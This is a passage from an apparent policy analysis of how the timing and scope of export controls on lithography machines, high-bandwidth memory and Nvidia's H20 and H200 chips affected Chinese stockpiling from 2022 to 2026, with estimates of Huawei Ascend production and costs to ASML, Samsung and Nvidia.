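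The Dutch response to later proposals, however, suggests that coercion has drawbacks. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that new American restrictions on ASML went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Washington needs Dutch officials to check licences and watch for shell companies, and they could become less willing to do so. ASML would also lose a lot by complying. In 2024 China bought 41 percent of its new machines and the United States only 17 percent, so American leverage over the company depends more on parts and technology than on sales.

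Toolmakers' financial objections to export controls are weaker for advanced machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, regardless of which country makes them. If China can't make advanced chips, factories elsewhere will buy the machines. This is less true of older machines, since companies outside China are reluctant to build plants for ordinary chips when Chinese ones may flood the market. A ban that included older machines would therefore cost ASML more than one limited to advanced machines.

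Negotiating also narrowed Washington's controls. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, although the same package restricted foreign memory for AI chips. CSIS thinks the toolmakers found CXMT's orders too attractive to give up. It also cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes report that Japan had argued forcefully against listing the company. Patel called CXMT the largest buyer of equipment in China.

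Greg Allen concludes in the CSIS analysis that fast, simple and frequently updated controls work better than well-designed ones that come too late. This advice fits etching and coating equipment, where BIS took two years to strengthen the checks suppliers must make on their customers. It fits lithography less well, because the Dutch controls covered few of the machines China was buying.

### What earlier or broader controls would have blocked

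ASML expected the Dutch restrictions to cost it 10 to 15 percent of its Chinese sales in 2024. If they had started in October 2022 and blocked the same fraction of sales in 2023, China would have received €0.6 billion to €1 billion less equipment, or roughly nine to thirteen immersion machines at ASML's average 2023 price of about €72 million. The real number could be a few times higher, because buyers had good reason to ask for the restricted models first.

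A ban on all immersion machines would have blocked far more than faster controls alone. These machines made up about 70 percent of ASML's sales outside EUV in both 2023 and 2024. If China bought them in the same proportion, it received about 150 over the two years, worth around €11 billion. That estimate is probably too high, since advanced factories elsewhere also need immersion machines, but even half as many would be several times the effect of faster controls alone. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, also says that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multipatterning to make advanced chips with them.

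Officials could have seen the need for a broader ban in October 2022, because SMIC had been selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV since at least July. But a broader ban would also have hit makers of ordinary chips, who bought many of the machines, and given the Dutch government even more reason to refuse. A broad ban also makes speed more important. If Washington had announced one and then waited 15 months for the Dutch, buyers could have used that time to order every immersion machine ASML could deliver.

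### The MATCH Act and Chinese buying since 2024

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to address this problem. The original bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give allies 150 days to match American controls on key equipment. If they didn't, the United States would have to apply its own controls to their exports. The bill also covers servicing, so it would affect machines already in China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor in the Senate, complains that allies sell tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to sell (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

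The bill's sponsors also want controls on whole companies rather than individual factories. They hope to stop Chinese chipmakers from buying equipment for older plants and moving it to advanced ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains.

Lawmakers have already narrowed the bill. An early amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes a softened version. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, said this version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld,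 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had yet to vote on the defence bill.

The Dutch parliament has warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen said in October that the bill would speed up Chinese development of rival machines, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

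That month ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible if they lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML. But if Chinese machines are that far behind, a ban could hold Chinese chipmakers back for years before a replacement was ready.

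The bill lets officials extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but they must first certify that the extension is worth the risk of further stockpiling and report what they have done to prevent it. However, the original text does not freeze deliveries during the first 150 days. If it became law at the end of 2026 with those deadlines, the controls on allied machines would take effect in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. Buyers would have had 14 to 17 months' warning from the bill's introduction, about as long as they had before the Dutch deliveries stopped.

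ASML's figures so far show no rush like that of 2023 and 2024. Its Chinese sales were higher than it expected in 2025, when China accounted for 33 percent of revenue. In April 2025, analysts told Reuters that fear of further controls was keeping orders for older DUV machines high. But Dassen dismissed the stockpiling explanation that October, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*, and ASML forecast a significant fall in Chinese sales for 2026.

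A year later, ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. ASML's worldwide sales would have to grow by 65 percent in one year for that smaller share to match China's 2025 purchases, so Chinese purchases have probably fallen. That fits Greg Allen's prediction that buyers would eventually cut back, while the strong sales of 2025 fit Patel's view that the spending would last longer than expected. But Fouquet says Chinese demand remains strong, and ASML is already discussing orders for 2030 with customers. Chinese companies may therefore want to stockpile again and find that ASML has few machines to spare.

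## High-bandwidth memory and unpackaged AI chips, 2023 to 2025

SMIC had the machines to make the processor dies for Huawei's AI chips in China, but Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no Chinese company could make in volume. BIS did not restrict sales of HBM to China until December 2024, and by the end of that month Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million stacks. Huawei had also obtained more than two million dies from TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for it since 2020.

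### How dies and memory become one chip

One factory makes the dies and another makes the memory. A packaging company then mounts them side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose dense copper wiring connects them through thousands of short data paths. A packaging failure can ruin good dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei loses one package in five.

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The Ascend 910B has one die and 64 gigabytes of memory, and the newer 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes. The stockpiled stacks held 16 gigabytes each, so both models need four stacks per die. Before packaging losses, the number of 910Cs that Huawei can make is:

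910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

With two million dies and four million stacks, for example, Huawei could make 500,000 chips and would have a million dies left over.

### Buying before the rule

BIS's 2022 and 2023 restrictions on AI processors left out HBM, apart from some limits on particular users and uses, which CSIS considers too small to matter. Patel estimated that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. Chinese chip designers could therefore freely buy the most expensive part of an AI chip, while the finished chip needed a licence.

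Only three companies sold HBM in large amounts, and two of them had little for China. Micron had stopped selling it there in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold nearly all its output through 2025. But Samsung needed other customers because its HBM, according to Patel, wasn't good enough for Nvidia's best products.

Asia Financial's *China's Huawei, Baidu Stockpile Samsung Chips to Beat US Curbs*, based on an August 2024 Reuters report, says Huawei, Baidu and many start-ups had been buying more Samsung HBM since early 2024. Tencent also bought it. China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory then on sale.

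Some of this early buying was probably ordinary. Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips, so it needed memory whatever Washington was planning. But buyers also had reason to expect controls. CSIS reports that American commentators were naming HBM as a logical next target by about February 2024, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for making HBM that month. Reuters reported in late July that the next controls would probably cover HBM. Buyers had about five months' warning counting from the Reuters report, or more than ten counting from February.

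In August, Reuters' sources expected the new controls that month. The controls came out almost four months later, in a package that also covered chipmaking equipment and had involved long talks with allies. The HBM control didn't depend on those talks in the same way, because Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment. BIS could therefore restrict it through the foreign direct product rule without waiting for South Korea to pass its own control.

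### The last month of legal sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A sale to China needs a licence if the memory stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 3.3. BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence. According to CSIS, this blocks HBM2E and everything newer. Sellers can still supply the older HBM2, but only directly to the final user and not for AI chips.

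The rule formally took effect at once, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it, according to a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). On the day the rule was released, Schneider predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays.

Patel attributed the delay to the stock that suppliers already held. When Washington cut off Nvidia's chips, a worldwide shortage let Nvidia sell them elsewhere. HBM2E had few other buyers by the time of the HBM ban, so an immediate ban would have left Samsung with memory it could hardly sell. Patel was harsher about the warning period as a whole, complaining in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the government had "telegraphed the bans on HBM for nine months".

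Schneider's prediction seems to have been right. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks directly, seven million of them in the month between the rule's publication and its compliance date. Other suppliers and indirect shipments bring their total to 13 million. Samsung could hardly have made seven million stacks for one market in a month, so many must have been in storage, which fits Patel's explanation. These are outside estimates, however, and Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million figure, so its agreement is not an independent check.

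The purchases far exceeded what Huawei was using at the time. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. Each chip needed four stacks of memory and one package in five was lost, so production used about 2.5 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei, which would last four years at the 2024 rate.

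### The dies that TSMC made

The dies came to light when the research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found that TSMC had made the processor. Taipei Times (2024) reports that after TSMC learned of the discovery, it notified the US government in October 2024 and stopped shipments to a customer at about the same time. According to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had reported an order for something that resembled Huawei's processor.

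Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. But Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910 dies and that Huawei now had all of them. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, puts the number of dies at 2.9 million.

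The Commerce Department reacted quickly by ordering TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to China, and TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other customers that it would stop making their most advanced designs on 13 November, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. The restriction covered processes of 7 nanometres and below, and TSMC needed US permission for each customer. In January 2025, BIS issued an interim final rule to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with the controls on advanced chips (Federal Register, 2025).

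Huawei's stock of dies is poor evidence for imposing controls sooner, because the control had already been in force for four years. The check on who would receive the dies failed. But a broader rule could have helped. If TSMC had needed permission for every advanced AI chip it made for a Chinese company from October 2023, officials could have questioned the order before TSMC filled it.

### How many chips the two stocks allowed

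The table below combines the two estimates of dies with two estimates of Huawei's share of the memory stockpile, 80 percent and 100 percent. The last column deducts the one-in-five loss that Epoch AI estimates for packaging.

| TSMC dies | HBM stacks | 910Cs the dies allow | 910Cs the memory allows | 910Cs after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 10.4 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 0.8 million |
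| 2.0 million | 13 million | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 2.9 million | 10.4 million | 1.45 million | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 2.9 million | 13 million | 1.45 million | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |

The two stocks were therefore enough for roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million finished 910Cs. CSIS's low estimate, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, is about 750,000, which implies that a quarter of the packages fail. If Huawei used some of the parts for 910Bs, it got more chips, but each 910B had half the dies and memory of a 910C.

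In three of the four rows, the dies run out before the memory. But Huawei could add dies from SMIC, while it had almost no Chinese HBM to add. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. With those dies included, memory limited Huawei to 1.0 to 1.3 million 910Cs after losses.

China's negotiators apparently saw it the same way. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

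### When the memory ran out

In March 2025, CSIS thought Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). That September, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of memory by the end of the year and Huawei to use up the TSMC dies within nine months. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for 280,000 more 910Cs and would use it up during the year.

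The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about 2024. Epoch AI deducts 7.6 million stacks, including losses, for about 300,000 910Bs from late 2024 and 610,000 910Cs from 2025. Patel and colleagues give higher figures of 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. With the same assumptions about losses, those chips would have used 9.8 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, leaving enough for only about 60,000 more 910Cs.

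By either count, growing production used up the stock faster. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei ended 2024 with enough memory for about three more years at that year's rate of use. But it used almost three times as much in 2025, so the supply lasted little more than a year.

Total output kept growing after that, which Patel and colleagues had not expected. They thought that without smuggling Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, because CXMT would produce only about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates output in 2026 at 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025:

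| Model | Chips in 2026 (estimate) | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese HBM, but Huawei got around part of the shortage by redesigning its product. Huawei describes the memory in its 950PR chip as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that it is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. The 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the 910C, so it is better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer.

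The 430,000 910Cs also include about 150,000 that Huawei could make only because using smuggled HBM in 2025 left more of the stockpile available. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Together, the 1.5 million chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Without the old stockpile and smuggled memory, Huawei would have only the 950PR and the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

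### Chinese memory and the price of the shortage

Chinese HBM was still scarce in late 2026. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation Nvidia adopted for its Blackwell chips. In October, Reuters' sources said CXMT would start limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that a month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

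AI chip prices in China rose as the stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shrank. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Huawei has also asked some customers to find HBM themselves, and a single unit now costs about $4,000 in China, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

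HBM was scarce everywhere in 2026, so the export control isn't the only cause. But Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers typically paid several times as much for grey-market HBM as buyers elsewhere did. A ban on legal sales can explain that difference, but the shortage can't because it was worldwide.

### Would an earlier control have mattered more here?

If BIS had enforced the rule on the day it was published, Samsung could not have shipped the last seven million stacks. Assuming 80 percent of them went to Huawei and one package in five failed, those stacks held enough memory for 560,000 910Cs. Without them, Huawei would have run short between about April and July 2025, instead of around the end of 2025 or during 2026.

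That is a large effect for a single month. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the processing power of an H100 on paper, so the lost chips would have equalled about 450,000 H100s, compared with about 155,000 for the A800s and H800s that China bought legally in a whole year. This comparison overstates the Ascends' usefulness, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and its customers get less out of each chip.

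Huawei would have replaced some of the loss. An earlier shortage would have given smugglers more business and Huawei a reason to design something like the 950PR sooner. However, CXMT didn't have enough of the slower memory for hundreds of thousands of those chips until early 2026. Chinese companies could also have bought more H20s, which BIS still allowed at the end of 2024, but they would have needed about three million to match the processing power of the lost Ascends.

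Samsung would have borne most of the cost. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, the seven million stacks were worth about $1.7 billion. Samsung might have sold a few elsewhere at a discount. The loss would still have been serious for one company in an allied country, but BIS could have reduced it without a grace period by acting before Samsung had built up so much stock. The TSMC order shows that the Commerce Department could restrict a foreign supplier within about a month of learning of a problem.

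Including HBM in the October 2023 rule would have done more than removing the grace period. It could have blocked nearly all of the 13 million stacks, enough for about a million 910Cs after losses. Huawei would then have entered 2024 with plenty of dies on the way and no legal source of suitable memory. Officials already had good reason to consider controlling HBM, because AI chips had depended on it for years and the Mate 60 Pro had shown in August 2023 that SMIC could make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei.

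Of the cases up to 2024, HBM best supports acting earlier. The eventual rule covered exactly what buyers were rushing to get, one company supplied most of it, and each stack could go into only one chip. The stock also ran down before Chinese factories could replace it, so an earlier control would have added months of shortage when Huawei had no good alternative. By contrast, issuing the October 2022 rule earlier would still have allowed the A800, and an earlier Dutch control would have blocked only a few of the lithography machines that China bought.

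## The H20 ban and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In the first half of 2025, Washington stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, the main AI chip the company could still sell there, with a letter that took effect immediately. By contrast, it gave companies about 120 days to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, then dropped the rule before most of it applied. Chinese companies had expected the H20 ban for months and ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in early 2025. Nvidia delivered $4.6 billion worth between late January and the ban.

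### What the H20 was good for

AI developers use chips to train models and then to run them for users, which engineers call inference. Training takes a lot of arithmetic, and the H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's processing power. Inference depends more on memory. A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each time the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. At 3.35 terabytes a second, the speed CSIS gives for modern HBM, a chip can read a 67-gigabyte model 50 times a second, so it can add at most about 50 words or parts of words a second to a single answer, however fast its processor is.

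Nvidia reduced the H20's processing power to fit the 2023 thresholds but kept its memory fast, because the thresholds did not cover memory. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* puts the H20 at roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its capability for inference, but Tom's Hardware reports that some experts think it can beat the H100 on certain workloads. Both could be right, since processing a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends mainly on fast memory.

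Some buyers may have trained models on the H20 anyway. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said Tencent had installed H20s at a site used to train a large model, and that this very probably broke existing US limits on supercomputers.

### Nine months of warning

In July 2024, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it "highly likely" that Washington would ban the H20 at its annual review of export controls in October, according to Quartz's *Nvidia could find a key part of its China business blocked*. They expected the ban to name the chip, lower the limit on computing power or cap memory capacity. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Enhancing Chip Export Restrictions to China* (2024) reported that Nvidia could lose about $12 billion in revenue.

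The ban didn't come in October, and the December 2024 package did not cover the H20. But Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for a ban during 2024, and by February 2025 Reuters had reported that the Trump administration was considering one. Buyers had about nine months' warning, counting from the Jefferies forecast, although they couldn't know the date.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operated. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The filing disclosed the requirement on 15 April, six days after it took effect, so buyers who learned of it there could not place a last order.

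The licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, so officials were no longer relying on processing power alone. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308, a similar product for China, also needed a licence.

### What buyers ordered and what arrived

According to Nikkei Asia, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One source said the ban stopped Nvidia from delivering the full amount. Another valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion and said chips worth several billion dollars had arrived. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, wrote that the companies had accumulated a million H20s, but Nikkei's report supports only that they requested that many.

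The Information gave a higher total, reporting that Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion in orders in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a potential ban.

The best figures for deliveries are in the results Nvidia (2025) published that May. The table below compares them with the reported orders. It converts dollars into chips at about $12,000 per chip, based on analysts' estimates in Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion.

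| | Value | Approximate number of H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from all Chinese companies, January–March 2025 | at least $16 billion | 1.3 million |
| Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over $12 billion | 1 million |
| Sold from 27 January until the ban | $4.6 billion | 380,000 |
| Not shipped by 27 April because of the ban | $2.5 billion | 210,000 |
| Sales Nvidia expected to lose from 28 April to 27 July | $8 billion | 670,000 |

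Nvidia's three figures total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in reported orders, so the press accounts are probably about right. The three big companies received at most 38 percent of the million chips they wanted, and that assumes nobody else in China got any.

### Fear of a ban or demand for DeepSeek?

The size of the orders doesn't show how much of the buying was stockpiling. In February 2025, six people told Reuters that orders were rising because of booming demand for DeepSeek's models. Tencent began adding DeepSeek to its WeChat app that month, and smaller companies in health care and education were buying servers with H20s. Reuters noted that the threat of a ban could also be a factor, but its sources didn't give that as the reason.

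A Chinese technology executive quoted by Nikkei Asia said every major company had been stockpiling H20s because a ban was widely expected, but added that the chip performed well and was still legal. A company that needs more chips and fears a ban can order for both reasons without ranking them.

The $4.6 billion of deliveries took 72 days. How much of this was extra depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the threat:

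| Normal purchases per year | Normal purchases in 72 days | Extra purchases | Extra, in months of normal purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion (the 2024 level) | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 2.2 |
| $18 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.7 |
| $24 billion | $4.7 billion | none | 0 |

The first row probably overstates the stockpile. The three companies called a million chips a year's supply, but Nvidia sold that many in all of China in 2024, so their needs had evidently grown. However, the table leaves out any H20s they had put aside before late January.

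If purchases were going to double every year, 2.2 months of extra stock would have lasted about two months. Even if buyers had stored every chip delivered in those 72 days, the stock would have lasted only about four months, taking the 2024 level as normal. The full year's stock that the three companies wanted would have lasted nine months. The immediate ban therefore kept the stockpile below half of what they had planned, and probably far below.

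An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business met them after the ban and told Nikkei Asia that they were "very calm" and still planned to build more data centres that year. This account is second-hand, and customers rarely tell a supplier that they are in trouble. Chinese companies also had other options. They were looking into buying Nvidia chips abroad, and data centre operators had sped up their testing of Huawei's Ascend chips.

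Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that domestic chips or cloud services could partly replace the H20 for small and medium-sized models, but that large ones would suffer. For training, he was more worried about China's older H100s and H800s running out. If he was right, the H20 stockpile mainly helped Chinese companies serve more users and did less to help them develop new models.

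### The Diffusion Rule and the rush to ship abroad

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and companies had until mid-May to comply with most of it. The rule would have required licences for data centre chips such as the H200 and GB200 almost everywhere. It divided the world into three tiers and put most countries in the second, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

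The Information reported that Nvidia and cloud providers such as Oracle were rushing chips and servers from the United States to data centres abroad before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, because it would cap how much computing capacity they could add there. Oracle asked some suppliers to ship unfinished products for assembly overseas. Nvidia had spent months urging customers in Asia to order advanced chips as soon as possible. The report gave no total for these shipments.

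This rush resembled the one for H20s, but the buyer was Oracle, an American company that planned to install the servers in its own data centres and that Washington could still regulate afterwards. Chinese companies were already barred from buying these chips, so the rush did not directly add to what they owned. Most of it was buying earlier than planned, because Oracle would have bought and installed much of this equipment later anyway.

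It could still have helped China indirectly, since Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres and smugglers can divert chips on the way there. How much it helped depends on who used those data centres, which a count of chips leaving the United States doesn't show.

In May the government announced that it would rescind the rule, although the formal repeal came later. Companies had hurried to beat a limit that never took effect. The published rule was enough to start this rush without speeches or leaks, because it gave companies a date to work towards.

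Starting the Diffusion Rule immediately would have prevented the rush but caused much more disruption than the H20 letter did. The letter covered one company's product line, sold only to customers in countries that officials already treated as a risk. The rule affected buyers and sellers in most of the world, including friendly countries, and many would have needed licences on the first day. The grace period also gave a new administration time to abandon the rule before most companies had to comply.

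### The July reversal

The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales as part of talks with China over rare earth magnets, which many industries need and whose export Beijing had restricted. Members of both parties in Congress condemned the decision, according to *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

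Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, according to the same report, and ordered another 300,000 from TSMC because Chinese demand was so strong. A Chinese company that had a year's supply in the spring would have had little reason to order more three months later, so the stockpiles were probably small compared with what companies needed. But some buyers may have been stocking up again in case Washington banned the chips again.

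Few of those chips reached China. The government granted licences in August, and officials said they expected it to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue, but they never published a rule requiring this. Nvidia made about $60 million under those licences, enough to buy about 5,000 chips at the 2024 price.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle to H20 sales in China. Quartz reported that Chinese regulators discouraged companies from using the chip over security concerns. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s H20 China AI GPU Is Now Completely Banned In The Country*, Jefferies said that no Chinese company would place orders and that Nvidia had suspended packaging of the chip. Chinese companies had wanted the chips in July, so Beijing was probably more concerned with building up domestic suppliers than with filling Chinese data centres quickly.

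Beijing's resistance did not last. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that licensed sales of Hopper chips to China later reached $2.4 billion in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

### What the sudden ban cost

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, complained in the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the ban came without a grace period to sell existing stock. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for materials it had agreed to buy. It had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials.

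Unlike the A800 and H800 in 2023, the H20 had few buyers outside China. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell it elsewhere, because it had only about 14 percent of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chips. Kress said it had no other market, but Nvidia (2025) reported that in the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

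Nvidia could afford the loss. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69 percent from a year earlier. The $10.5 billion of H20 sales that it lost or expected to lose by late July was about 5 percent of its full-year revenue, which Nvidia (2026) reported as $215.9 billion. A smaller supplier that sold one product in one market might not have survived a similar ban.

Part of the charge also came from a risk Nvidia chose to take. Although analysts had been predicting a ban since the previous summer, Nvidia built up stock and purchase commitments for a rush of orders that it could fill only if the ban was delayed. It would have made a large profit if the ban had come in June. Governments have little reason to protect suppliers from that kind of loss, because a supplier that expects a grace period will build more stock for buyers to rush to purchase.

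A grace period would have let most of those chips through. With the same 120 days as the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia could have kept delivering H20s until early August. Its forecasts suggest it would have delivered about 875,000 more by late July, while the stock it still held then suggests at least 600,000. In processing power, that equals 90,000 to 130,000 H100s. Even the 30 days that BIS allowed for most of the October 2023 rules would have let through about 300,000 H20s at the pace Nvidia expected, and possibly twice as many if it had shipped all its stock.

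Whether that was worth the cost depends on how one values the H20. The chip sold for $12,000 and had 15 percent of an H100's processing power, so the ban cost Nvidia about $80,000 in sales for each H100's worth of compute it kept out of China. Enforcing the HBM rule on the day BIS published it would have cost Samsung less than $4,000 for each H100's worth of Ascend chips prevented. The gap is smaller if the H20 is as good as an H100 for some inference work, but the H20 ban still cost about three times as much. A sudden ban on a scarce component is cheaper because it also leaves the buyer's other parts unused.

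The reversals did separate harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said restarting the H20's supply chain would take nine months, while the rules had changed twice in four months. Suppliers can't plan production around such changes, and Chinese customers have a good reason to choose a domestic chip even if it is worse. This harm came more from unpredictable policy than from speed, since a ban that took effect overnight and stayed in place would have caused less of it.

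Huang also repeated the critics' argument that controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers, and said a $50 billion market was effectively closed to American companies. But Beijing was reluctant to buy the H20 when it became available again, which suggests that the Chinese government would have supported those chipmakers even without the controls.

### What an earlier or broader control would have changed

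The H20 did not change between December 2024 and its ban in April 2025. If BIS had included it in the December package, with immediate effect, it would have stopped the sale of at least the 380,000 chips that Nvidia sold between late January and the ban. Together, those chips have about as much processing power as 57,000 H100s.

BIS could have stopped far more by limiting memory and interconnect bandwidth in October 2023, as the government did in the April letter. That would have blocked the H20 from the start and kept out nearly 1.4 million of them, with as much compute as about 207,000 H100s and more than China gained from the A800 and H800. Chinese companies would have replaced some of the missing H20s with Ascends or smuggled chips, but Huawei was making only about half a million Ascends a year in 2024.

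According to Kress, Nvidia sold the H20 with the Biden administration's approval, and the government needed only a letter to stop it. Slow procedure therefore wasn't the main cause of the long delay, and a faster process would not have helped while officials were willing to allow the sales.

The broader test also made another redesign harder. Huang told investors that Nvidia could not scale back Hopper, the chip design used in the H20, any further to comply. He had reason to stress the damage, but Nvidia was still reporting in February 2026 that it could not make a competitive data centre chip for China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

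## The H200 and RTX Pro 5500, December 2025 to November 2026

Beijing's resistance to the H20 in 2025 was an early sign that China might not buy every good chip it can get, contrary to what the stockpiling argument usually assumes. The H200 is a better test because it is far more powerful than the H20 and no Chinese chip can match it. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and Chinese companies ordered about two million. Eleven months later, about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wouldn't let large numbers into the mainland.

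### What Washington allowed

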